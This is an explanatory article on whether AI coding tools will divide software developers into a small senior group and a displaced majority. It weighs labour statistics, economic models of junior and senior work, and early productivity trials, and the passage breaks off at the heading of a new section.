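# Will AI Split Software Developers into a Senior Few and a Displaced Majority?

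## The claim and the terms it depends on

Software developers design, write and maintain computer programs. Since 2022, more and more of them have worked with generative AI, systems that produce text or program code on request, and many people now forecast that these systems will divide the occupation in two. In the usual version, a small group of experienced developers directs the AI systems and earns more for it, while most other developers lose their jobs or never get one. The forecast draws attention from well outside the industry because AI is further along in software than in other office work, and what happens to developers may later happen to other workers. By late 2026, several studies had found that firms were hiring fewer beginners, but the total number of developers was still rising. Whether this supports the forecast depends largely on what "split" means, and people use the word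 in different ways.

### How software work is organised

In May 2025 American employers had 1,687,890 software developers and 92,230 computer programmers on their payrolls, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Testers (186,740), web developers (70,190) and designers of web and digital interfaces (113,330) bring the total to about 2.15 million. The Bureau surveys employers and leaves out the self-employed, so a developer who loses a job and sets up alone drops out of the count. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026), by the economist Bessen, puts the number of US developers at 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than in 2022. Pitchgrade's *AI vs. Software Engineering* (2026), a web page from a company that makes presentation software, gives 4.4 million. The gap between Bessen's figure and the Bureau's figure for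 software developers is about twice the growth Bessen reports, so trends should be measured within a single series.

Headlines often blur developers and programmers. According to *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook, developers work out what users need, design the program and plan how its pieces fit together, and programmers then write the code. The Bureau adds that some developers write code themselves, and in practice most do. Median pay in May 2025 was $135,980 for developers and $100,390 for programmers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, that programming jobs were already shrinking before generative AI because programmers mostly carry out other people's designs.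 A collapse in the number of programmers therefore continues an earlier decline in a small occupation and is weak evidence about the 1.69 million developers.

Neither title indicates experience. Employers rank that separately, as junior, mid-level or senior, with a step or two above senior in larger firms. Fuchs (2026), in a blog post, describes the old software organisation as a pyramid, with a few seniors at the top, a wider band of mid-level people and a wide base of juniors who fixed bugs, wrote tests and read unfamiliar code. In Fuchs's view, that tedious work trained people more or less by accident. Pitchgrade's model team of 2024 is widest in the middle, with two seniors on design and hard features, four mid-level developers writing most of the program, and two juniors on tests, bugs and simple features. In both accounts, juniors learn on small jobs. The Bureau's handbook lists no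 on-the-job training for the occupation. That may be fair as a description of formal requirements, but it leaves out this informal learning, which is most of what people are worried about here.

A tech lead is an experienced developer who divides up the work, sets the design, reviews other developers' code and is responsible for the result, usually without being their line manager. Some firms make this role a formal step on their career ladder. At Atlassian, an Australian software company, level P60 marks the move from "Deep Engineer" to "Tech Lead", and according to Atlassian's *The lens problem*, AI now forces everyone to make that move earlier.

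Researchers rarely see a firm's own job levels, and they separate junior from senior developers in different ways. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares workers aged 22 to 25 with older ones. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses job titles and work histories from LinkedIn. Someone who retrained at forty and started last year counts as experienced by age but probably as junior by job history.

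What "AI" refers to has also changed, from coding assistants to coding agents. A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while a person writes the program. The standard example is GitHub Copilot, which went on sale to large companies in January 2023. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task, running and testing code as it goes, and a person checks the result. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2026), Orosz describes spending a winter break giving mid-sized tasks to the newest models. Orosz put a few hundred lines into production after some prompting, reviewing the output and checking whether the tests passed. Orosz places the tipping point at the models released in November and December 2025.

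Much of the evidence was collected before that date. Raymond and Dillon's data stop in June 2025, so their study covers assistants. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to examine assistants and agents separately. Both sped up coding, but with agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent more of the code back, which limited the gain in finished software. Findings about jobs based on data from before 2026 therefore mostly concern assistants, and agents may not have the same effect.

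### What would count as a split

The claim covers everyone who works as a developer, plus everyone who, over some period, left the occupation for reasons other than retirement or tried to enter it and failed. Each person ends up either outside the occupation or in a junior, mid-level or senior job. A two-way split, or bimodal outcome, is a distribution of these people, whatever its cause, with one peak in secure senior jobs, another outside the occupation, and few people in between. For the outsiders to be a "displaced majority", they must also make up more than half of the group.

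The claim is about employment and seniority taken together, because neither variable is enough on its own to test for two peaks. A person either has a developer job or doesn't, so any fall in jobs at all yields two groups. If the forecast came true in full, nearly everyone still on payrolls would be senior, and payroll data would show only one peak. The other peak would consist of people whom those data no longer cover, so testing the claim means finding out what became of them.

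Some versions of the claim are about pay, which could have two peaks among developers who are still employed. The usual statistics cannot show whether it does. The Bureau reports that in May 2025 a tenth of developers earned under $82,460 and a tenth earned over $214,670, but a spread that wide can have one peak or two. Faster raises for seniors would widen the spread, but a second peak would form only if a smaller share of developers earned mid-range pay.

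Pitchgrade puts the productivity gain from AI at three to four times for an average engineer and eight to twelve times for a highly skilled one. Even if that is right, a multiplier that rises smoothly with skill would widen the range of output without obviously dividing engineers into two groups. That division would require something more like a threshold. McKelvey Connect (2026), a careers site at Washington University in St. Louis, describes a rising bar that some engineers clear while others compete for "a shrinking pool of purely implementation-focused roles".

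Small numbers make the rival outcomes easier to compare. The head counts below are invented. They start from an occupation of 100 people.

| Outcome | Junior | Mid-level | Senior | All in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Two-way split | 3 | 7 | 30 | 40 |
| Uniform fall | 12 | 16 | 12 | 40 |
| Loss of beginners only | 5 | 40 | 30 | 75 |
| Loss of the middle | 30 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
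| Seniority-biased change, same total | 15 | 40 | 45 | 100 |

The two-way split and the uniform fall each eliminate sixty jobs. All thirty seniors keep their jobs in the split, but eighteen lose them in the uniform fall, where experience gives no protection. Loss of the middle is the only outcome that leaves jobs concentrated at two separate levels within the occupation. Seniority-biased technological change means technology that lowers the demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. In its purest form, shown in the bottom row, the total number of jobs stays the same. It still harms beginners, because there are fifteen fewer places for them and the extra seniors are people who were already in the trade.

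Much of the evidence people quote fits several of these cases at once. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey 2026), an article on a financial news site, reports figures from the job site Indeed on the occupations with the highest AI exposure. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or is seen doing, by some stated measure. In the most exposed occupations, the entry-level share of job advertisements fell from 29 to 10 percent between 2021 and 2026, while the senior share rose from 22 to 47 percent. Duprey reads this as a software market "splitting in two". But the figures cover every highly exposed occupation, not only software, and the junior share falls in all three of the two-way split, the loss of beginners and the seniority-biased case. Telling these apart requires head counts. Haldar notes, about two charts that seem to contradict each other, that advertisements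 measure what employers intend to do in the next few months, while employment counts measure who has a job.

A relative decline is a fall measured against a comparison group, and it can happen while the absolute number rises. If an occupation of 100 would have grown to 130 but grows only to 110, it has gained 10 jobs but has 20 fewer than it would have had, so the same change can be cited as growth or as decline. "Displaced", strictly used, describes people who had a job and lost it. Economists record these losses as separations, which include workers leaving an employer for any reason, such as resignation, layoff or retirement. Raymond and Dillon found that firms which adopted Copilot cut technical hiring by about 36 percent, with no detectable change in separations. On that evidence, the typical person harmed so far was never hired, and may never have been counted as a developer.

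### Who argues for a split, and who against

In July 2024 the developer Willison (2024) expected AI to make software cheaper and so to bring "a massively increased demand" for it. By the spring of 2025 the mood was less optimistic. Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* drew on interviews with more than 25 engineers, managers and others in the trade, many of whom said their companies had practically frozen junior hiring. Many also expected that hiring entry-level engineers would stop being worthwhile for most companies, while experienced engineers would stay valuable for a long time. Together these expectations make up most of the claim that AI will split the profession. Brynjolfsson and colleagues record that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five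 years. Taken literally, his prediction covers only beginners, not more senior workers.

The two popular images spread in January 2026, soon after the new models came out. Pitchgrade's page, dated 21 January, describes a "barbell effect" in which "a small number of highly skilled engineers become dramatically more productive" and a much larger number of less experienced developers lose what made them worth hiring. Further down, the page uses "barbell" to mean pay dividing into two tiers "with the middle hollowing out". The first passage describes displaced developers, while the second describes poorly paid juniors who still have jobs. Pitchgrade's own forecast is that employment in 2028 will be 25 to 35 percent below its 2024 level. That would be a severe loss, but at least 65 percent of the jobs would remain, so it falls short of a displaced majority. The page also cites figures for "mid-2026"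 despite its January date, so its numbers are best ignored, and it is useful here only as an example of how the term is used.

The term "K-shaped" comes from commentators' 2020 description of an economic recovery in which some people rose while others sank. JLW Newsletter's *The K-Shaped Future Is Here*, an anonymous newsletter of 30 January, applied it to developers, saying that gains go "only to those who know how to wield the tools" and that the rest are already falling behind. The term describes the directions in which the two groups are moving but not their sizes, so half of developers could be in the rising group. "Barbell", by contrast, implies a thin middle, and "a senior few" implies a small top.

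Some working engineers describe a starker choice between becoming a tech lead and leaving the field. In *Letting go*, the blogger 0x4d44 finds that directing AI agents takes a tech lead's skills more than raw technical knowledge. Having watched team leads fail, the blogger concludes that "not everyone will make it". *AI is removing the middle class of software engineering* (Herrengt, 2026) argues that the damage falls on the middle of the profession. It describes a senior developer who opens seven code reviews on a Monday morning, the first of them 24,506 lines long, and a colleague who cannot explain a feature built the week before. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, December 2026) reported that job advertisements for beginner developers fell 27 percent over four years, while senior pay jumped.

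Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case against mass displacement. They compare software work to a sandwich, with execution as the layer between deciding what to build and delivering something the team can answer for. They argue that AI squeezes the middle layer, but that better models will not remove the outer two because those depend on human judgement and accountability. Bessen points to the employment record. apenwarr (2026), in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, argues that engineers have been automating their own work for decades and "somehow we keep finding more engineering to do". None of this rules out an uneven outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan say that seniority, geography and type of firm will affect which engineers gain and which lose, so they reject the idea of a displaced majority but leave open whether senior developers will have an advantage.

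Others also expect a divide but draw it elsewhere. Danjou argues in *AI Won't Kill Juniors. It Will Expose Seniors* that juniors are used to learning and will adapt, while the people at risk are seniors who stopped developing their skills once they could write good code. Dash (2026) distinguishes people who code as a nine-to-five job from those who have coded for pleasure since childhood, and expects both to have a hard time. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, finds that the winners tend to be senior and to live in the Global North, a geographic difference that American payroll data cannot show.

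### The seven premises

The full claim needs seven things to be true. They are separable, and plenty of the people above accept some and reject others.

1. **AI does junior work and complements senior work.** To complement work is to make it more valuable. An interviewee at a large technology company told Second Thoughts that experienced engineers can look at a big chunk of not-quite-right code, see quickly what is wrong and fix it, and so gain from having more of it to look at. Fuchs adds that juniors are losing work from a second direction, to people outside engineering who now automate small tasks themselves. The contrary view, which apenwarr holds, is that AI raises the floor and may help weaker developers most.

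2. **Demand for software will not grow enough to absorb the people freed.** If one developer can now do the work of two, customers have to want about twice as much software for the number of developers to hold steady. How far they respond is the elasticity of demand: the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is high. Goedecke, a working engineer, doubts that it will save anyone, since agents can also fix and clean up the extra code, and many engineers were counting on that job. If this premise fails, the likeliest result is the bottom row of the table, a more senior occupation of the same size or larger.

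3. **The losses fall on juniors.** Danjou disputes this, and so does everyone who writes about a vanishing middle. If losses fall evenly, there is no split, however many jobs go.

4. **AI is the cause.** Fenton blames layoffs on technology firms that took on far too many people while interest rates were near zero, from 2020 to 2022, and then had to correct. A split with that origin could be just as real for the people in it, but there would be no reason to expect it to deepen as models improve, and cheaper money might undo it.

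5. **The displaced leave the occupation.** Duprey writes that displaced coders are finding work elsewhere, "just not in software", and supports this only with figures for the whole economy, such as an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent. Those cannot show where any particular group went. Developers might instead take worse-paid developer jobs, move to firms outside the technology industry, or work for themselves. In the first two cases they would still be inside the occupation, and the outside peak would shrink.

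6. **The remaining jobs are supervisory.** The newsletter Engineering Leadership has the software engineer's role "becoming more like a Tech Lead role", and Kapoor and Narayanan compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who keeps control while the machine does the lifting. People on both sides of the argument agree on this more than on anything else. On its own it implies nothing about numbers: an occupation could consist entirely of supervisors and be larger than it is now.

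7. **The split lasts, because beginners can no longer become experts.** Some knowledge is codified, meaning that someone can write it down and teach it. Tacit knowledge comes only from doing the work, and juniors picked it up on the small fixes that, as The Engineering Manager's *Who will be the senior engineers of 2035?* puts it, AI is now absorbing. Allan (2026), in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a conference talk, calls the result a "supervision paradox": people need deep skill to oversee AI systems, and relying on those systems early keeps them from acquiring it. Osmani, in *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering*, expects a cut in the pipeline to show up as a shortage of leaders in five to ten years. A shortage ought to raise the price of seniors and so make training juniors worthwhile again, which would close the split. It may not, if each firm would rather hire a senior whom some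 other firm has paid to train.

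## Why AI might replace beginners and favour experts

Premise 1 holds that AI does the work of beginners and makes experienced developers more valuable. This could be true even though less experienced people usually gain the most in experiments where people use AI on a set task, which ought to make beginners a better bargain for employers. Everyone in such an experiment does the same task, whereas beginners and experts in a firm do different ones. AI can therefore help a beginner more than an expert at any given task and still take over most of what the firm hired the beginner to do. Economists have built several models based on this difference in tasks, and the models differ on who benefits.

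### Dividing the work between juniors and seniors

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, model a firm that makes one product from many tasks, ranked from simplest to most complex. Seniors may be better than juniors at every task, but their lead grows as the tasks get harder, which gives them a comparative advantage in complex work. The firm gives each task to whoever does it more cheaply, so juniors do the simpler tasks up to some level of complexity and seniors do the rest. If a senior earns one and a half times a junior's pay, seniors do only the tasks at which they are more than one and a half times as productive.

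In this firm, AI completely takes over the simplest tasks, up to a level of difficulty within the range that juniors handle. It also makes everyone more productive on the tasks that people keep, juniors at least as much as seniors. Holding the firm's output and wages fixed, Hosseini and Lichtinger show that the change in junior work is the sum of three effects, which they call displacement, productivity and reallocation.

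Displacement is the work juniors lose because AI now does it, so it can only reduce demand for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product takes 60 junior hours of routine coding and 40 senior hours of design and review. If AI writes the code that used to take 40 of the junior hours, juniors lose two thirds of their work on the product.

The productivity effect concerns the 20 junior hours that remain. Its sign depends on how easily the firm can make do with less of one kind of work and more of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below one, tasks go together in fairly fixed proportions: a payment page needs a certain amount of testing, and extra interface code is no use in its place. Juniors who work faster then simply finish sooner. When σ is above one, the firm can shift towards whatever has become cheap and may end up wanting more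 of it. In the model, AI multiplies the hours that juniors spend on a surviving task by

(P₁ / P₀)^σ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

where P₀ and P₁ are the firm's costs per unit of output before and after AI, and δ is the proportional gain in junior productivity. Say AI makes juniors 50 percent more productive and cuts the unit cost by 10 percent. With σ at 0.5 the multiplier is 0.77, so juniors lose 23 percent of those hours. With σ at 1 they lose 10 percent. With σ at 2 the multiplier is about 1.2, and they gain.

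Reallocation is the one effect that always favours juniors. If AI helps them more than it helps seniors, it becomes cheaper to give juniors some of the seniors' tasks. In the firm where seniors earn one and a half times as much, if AI raises junior productivity by 50 percent and senior productivity by 20 percent, the cut-off moves from 1.5 to 1.5 × (1.5 / 1.2), or 1.875. Juniors then also take on the tasks at which seniors used to be between 1.5 and 1.875 times as productive. The more steeply the seniors' lead rises with difficulty, the fewer tasks fall in that band. If AI helps both groups equally, the cut-off stays at 1.5.

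Juniors therefore lose when σ is one or less and few senior tasks shift to them. They can gain if σ is well above one. They can also gain if AI automates little and helps them much more than it helps seniors, as long as the seniors' lead rises gently.

In this model, seniors don't gain if σ is one or less. None of their tasks disappear, but they can lose some to juniors and need fewer hours for the rest, so their work stays flat or falls if output is constant. Junior work falls by more than senior work if AI automates a good deal, helps juniors only moderately more than seniors, and leaves few tasks near the cut-off that juniors could take over. Otherwise seniors may lose as much or more. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that steady or rising senior employment may come from firms producing more or from changes in wages, both of which they left out. The model therefore gives a reason for the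 first half of premise 1, that AI does junior work, but the second half needs support from elsewhere. The model also has only two kinds of worker, so it can't show what happens to mid-level developers.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in the text of 355,013 job advertisements, which they matched to a standard list of work tasks. At firms that had adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less likely to appear in junior advertisements after 2023. Senior advertisements showed no such pattern. Tasks that had mostly belonged to seniors did not measurably move into junior advertisements. These results support displacement fairly directly and suggest that reallocation, the juniors' main hope, has so far been weak. However, the work a new junior ends up doing may differ from what the employer advertised.

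Junior employment at these firms began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, even though the tools could automate much less then than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have been anticipating better tools. Hiring and dismissing people is costly, so a firm that expects to automate a job in two years has a reason not to fill it today. The researchers cannot test this directly. If they are right, part of the early fall reflected managers' expectations of AI, and it could reverse if those expectations were too high.

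The weakest assumption is that AI automates only junior tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements and judge whether current AI tools could do each one in much less time at the same quality. By this measure, senior jobs were on average more exposed than junior ones. This doesn't refute the framework, because a task that AI speeds up may still need a person, and Hosseini and Lichtinger can allow for some automation of senior work as long as more of it falls on juniors. But a high exposure score isn't enough to predict which group AI will replace. The advertisements also cover the whole economy, and the ranking could be different in software.

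### Experts who solve what others cannot

A second family of models does explain why experts might gain from AI. It builds on the economist Luis Garicano's 2000 description of firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which people who know less handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to people who know more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a version of this model.

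Each person in it has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is also the share of problems that person can solve alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask an expert, and each question takes up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, whether or not the expert knows the answer. The number of workers one expert can support is therefore

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If juniors solve 60 percent of their problems and ask an expert about the rest, and each question takes half a unit of the expert's time, one expert can support five juniors. If they solve 80 percent, the expert can support ten. An expert who can solve 95 percent of problems completes 0.95 of a problem per unit of time working alone, while a team of that expert and the five juniors completes 4.75. Expert knowledge is worth more when a larger team draws on it, which is why experts earn so much in the model.

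AI agents in this model are workers that a firm can rent in any quantity, all with the same level of knowledge. The result depends on how that level compares with people's. Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" when it knows about as much as the people who did routine work before it arrived. The best experts then switch to supervising AI agents, which are cheap and plentiful. Beginners lose out because they compete with the agents and because the experts left to help them know less. Ide and Talamàs point to investment banking, where researchers found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI took over tasks the juniors used to help with.

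When AI is "advanced", meaning that it knows as much as the former experts, beginners earn more because they can take their hard questions to a cheap AI system. The least knowledgeable start to gain somewhat before AI reaches expert level. The most knowledgeable people gain in either case, as long as questions take up little enough of their time for large teams to be worthwhile. People in between lose. Someone who knows exactly as much as the AI earns what it costs to rent an AI agent, which is always less than that person earned before. As the technology improves, the greatest losses shift from beginners towards the middle of the profession. This could lend some support to the view that mid-level developers will be hurt most, although the people who lose in the model take a pay cut and keep their jobs.

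Whether AI favours beginners or experts depends as much on its autonomy as on its knowledge. Ide and Talamàs also model AI that can only advise and cannot carry out work itself, and they give GitHub Copilot as an example for developers. The least knowledgeable workers gain the most from this kind of AI, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable do worse than they would with autonomous AI, and total output is lower. Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to reconcile the conflicting evidence. Most experiments that show gains for beginners tested AI as an adviser, while employers cutting entry-level posts seem to treat it as a basic co-worker. Software development is moving from coding assistants, which favour beginners, towards coding agents, which favour experts, so juniors' good results with assistants may not carry over.

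Nobody is unemployed in the basic model because Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and AI together can do. They also solve a version in which AI has more capacity than there is work. In that version, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people keep theirs to handle the problems it cannot solve. Of all the versions of these models, this one comes closest to the two-way split, but it also depends on premise 2, because the split arises only when the work runs out. How many experts remain depends on how good the AI is. If AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable would be worse off too.

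The argument so far ranks people and AI on one scale of knowledge, which describes software work poorly. An AI agent may know a programming language better than anyone on the team but not know why the billing system rounds the way it does. *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the hierarchy model to several kinds of knowledge, so that neither people nor AI rank higher overall. Together they can then solve problems that neither could solve alone. A junior who knows the customers could be useful in such a firm even if AI writes better code, and the simple ordering of winners and losers no longer holds.

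### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

People in the industry tend to argue that AI's effect on workers depends on the kind of knowledge they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge, which is the core of a formal education, but little tacit knowledge. AI may therefore be taking over the easily checked, process-heavy work that used to justify hiring them, while helping experienced staff get more done.

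Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, explains how AI can do both. Tasks that call for textbook knowledge are the most expert part of a beginner's job but the least expert part of an experienced worker's. For example, writing a standard database query is close to the best thing a new graduate can offer, while a senior developer is glad to be rid of it.

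Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this in their payroll data using a classification by Anthropic, which sorts requests to its AI system, Claude, into those that hand over a task and those that ask for help with one. For workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's share of handed-over tasks went with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower between November 2022 and June 2026. The effect shrank steadily with age. Greater use of Claude for help went with slightly faster growth for workers aged 41 to 49 (about 2.4 points) and for those over 50.

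The argument predicts this pattern, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it their most direct evidence on the mechanism, though they stress that it is descriptive and does not establish cause. The result covers all occupations, and the classification is based on how people use one company's product. The researchers also caution that the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations roughly halves when they control for how many workers in an occupation have degrees. Something else may be affecting graduate jobs, or AI may be replacing the codified knowledge people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

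Davis tests the idea with wages in 205 occupations, using the gap between experienced and entry-level pay as a rough measure of how much tacit knowledge an occupation requires. The median gap is 40 percent. In an occupation with no gap, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. Where the gap was among the largest, the same rise was associated with growth about 0.2 points higher. These differences fit the idea but are small. Pay can also rise with experience for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge, such as licences or employers rewarding long service.

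The deeper disagreement is over whether AI is confined to codified knowledge. Ide and Talamàs argue that it is not, because older software could only follow rules that someone had written down, while AI learns from examples and so picks up know-how that nobody could have written as rules. If they are right, tacit knowledge protects experts only until AI has been trained on enough examples of it. Software development produces many such examples, because programs, bug reports and code reviews are stored as text. What senior developers learn from meeting customers or watching a system fail is recorded much less.

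Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, adds that the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other, because people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case. This gives experts some protection even if AI masters all written knowledge, but it also gives beginners reason to worry about where they will acquire tacit knowledge (see premise 7).

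### When automation opens an occupation

In the models so far, a worker who can do only simple tasks loses out when AI learns to do them. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, look at whole occupations and reach the opposite conclusion for some of them. In their model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies. If automation removes the easy tasks, the job becomes more expert, so fewer people qualify and they earn more. If it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

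Their main example is two office jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their numbers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had taken training, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept counting and shelving. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. To test the pattern more widely, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations about four decades apart. They rated each task's expertise by the vocabulary of its description, treating words that are rare in everyday writing and specific to one field as a sign of specialised work. Occupations that lost their less expert tasks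 tended to shrink and pay more, while those that lost expert tasks tended to grow and pay less.

AI's effect on software developers depends on which part of their work it replaces. The need to write code has always kept outsiders out of the occupation. If AI removes that barrier, a hospital administrator who understands staff rotas can build a rota program, and many more people can do some version of the job for less money, as happened with inventory clerks. That outcome would not displace most developers. If developers must still judge whether a large system is sound, AI has removed only the easier part of the work, and the occupation becomes smaller and better paid, as it did for accounting clerks. Both could happen at once, with simple programs opening up to amateurs while jobs on large systems become harder to enter.

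The accounting clerks' path resembles the forecast split but has a different cause. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's firm, juniors lose work because the employer needs fewer of them. In Autor and Thompson's model, the employer would hire more people, but fewer can do the remaining work. That scarcity should raise the pay of those who qualify. Davis reports that since late 2022, employment in computer systems design has fallen 5 percent while average weekly pay there has risen 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. These figures resemble the accounting clerks' path, but they can't show which mechanism is at work, because average pay also rises when firms stop hiring low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

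Autor and Thompson also assume that customers buy much more of an occupation's output when it gets cheaper. They accept that firms may instead have had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which would also explain what happened to the clerks.

### What would reverse the result

In the example of the product that took 60 junior hours and 40 senior hours, AI removes 40 junior hours of routine code, and seniors spend 10 extra hours reviewing what it writes. At constant output, junior work falls by 67 percent, senior work rises by 25 percent and total hours fall by 30 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger's framework doesn't include the extra review, but it follows from the knowledge hierarchy, where somebody has to deal with whatever the AI agents get wrong. Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews take longer when agents write the code suggests that the extra review time is realistic.

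The table compares this result with four variations. The cost figures value a junior hour at 1 and a senior hour at 2, and exclude the price of the AI.

| Case | Junior hours | Senior hours | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| AI writes routine code, seniors review it | 20 (−67%) | 50 (+25%) | 70 (−30%) | 120 |
| The same, but review takes 40 extra hours | 20 (−67%) | 80 (+100%) | 100 (0%) | 180 |
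| The same as the second row, but AI also does 30 of the 50 senior hours | 20 (−67%) | 20 (−50%) | 40 (−60%) | 60 |
| The same as the second row, but juniors take over 20 senior hours and need 30 hours for them | 50 (−17%) | 30 (−25%) | 80 (−20%) | 110 |
| AI does 20 hours of design and no routine code | 60 (0%) | 20 (−50%) | 80 (−20%) | 100 |

Even the result in the second row, which fits the forecast, falls short of a displaced majority, because juniors lose 40 of the 100 hours of work and seniors pick up 10 of those. Costs fall by 14 percent, less than the drop in hours, because senior time is more expensive than the junior time it replaces. If seniors earned four times as much as juniors, the firm would save nothing.

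Heavy review leaves juniors just as badly off but makes the product more expensive than before, so no firm would choose it for long. Employers might go back to hiring juniors or wait for AI that needs less checking. Such AI leads towards the fourth row, where seniors lose half their hours too. Experts who count on tacit knowledge should worry about this case, because experience still helps a little but most of the work is gone for everyone.

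The last two rows reverse the forecast. In the final row, AI takes the hard work and leaves the routine work, as happened to the inventory clerks, and all the losses fall on seniors. That seems unlikely for software as a whole, given how readily AI writes routine code. The row above it, where seniors lose proportionally more than juniors, is more plausible. That result depends on how long a junior with AI needs for work that takes a senior an hour. If seniors earn twice as much, handing the work down saves money when the junior needs an hour and a half. When the junior needs more than two hours, it costs more than it saves, so the firm leaves the work with its seniors and the juniors stay at 20 hours.

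## Which developers gain most from AI tools

Whether it is worth giving senior work to a junior depends on how much AI speeds up each of them. Researchers have timed developers with and without AI since 2022, and most early experiments found larger gains for less experienced people. Taken alone, that is evidence against premise 1, in which AI replaces beginners and makes experts more valuable. But those experiments tested assistants that newer tools have since replaced, and the results for coding agents are less one-sided.

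### Early trials of coding assistants

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers online for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. They gave a random 45 of them Copilot, which then only suggested code as a person typed. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 55.8 percent. The estimate is rough because the groups were so small, and its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 21 to 89 percent.

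Developers saved about eight minutes less for each extra year of professional experience. This narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = 0.06). The participants had six years' experience on average, so the trial is a poor guide to people in their first job. Programmers aged 25 to 44 saved more time than younger ones, so age and experience, which labour economists both use to identify juniors, gave opposite results in this small sample. A later trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task and found a smaller saving, about 21 percent.

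*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest, starting with Microsoft in September 2022. The researchers counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. Using Copilot raised the weekly number by 26 percent (confidence interval roughly 6 to 46 percent). Take-up was slow, with only 8.5 percent of invited developers at Microsoft signing up in the first two weeks. The estimate therefore reflects developers who signed up because they were invited, and they may have had more to gain than most.

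Only the Microsoft data include job levels. There, Copilot raised pull requests by about 40 percent for developers in junior positions and 7 percent for those in senior ones. The gains were 39 percent for recent hires and 13 percent for longer-serving developers. This is the best evidence that assistants help juniors more, but neither gap is statistically significant (p = 0.13 by job level and 0.21 by tenure). "Recent hire" means anyone below the median tenure, which was somewhere between two and four years, so the group can include developers with decades of experience elsewhere. The share of compile attempts that succeeded hardly changed for juniors or seniors, so the juniors' extra output doesn't seem to have come from carelessness.

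Comparing everyone Microsoft invited to use Copilot with everyone it did not, whether or not they used it, gives a firmer result. Invited juniors produced 13 percent more pull requests than uninvited juniors, while invited seniors produced 8 percent fewer than uninvited seniors. This gap between juniors and seniors is very unlikely to be chance. Part of it is probably because juniors were somewhat more likely to try Copilot at all (79 percent against 74 percent by the end).

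Other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, covers six papers that examine developers' experience. Five found that juniors benefited. Of those five, two found smaller gains for seniors, one found no significant effect and one found a decline. The sixth found that only experienced developers benefited.

### Experienced developers on code they know

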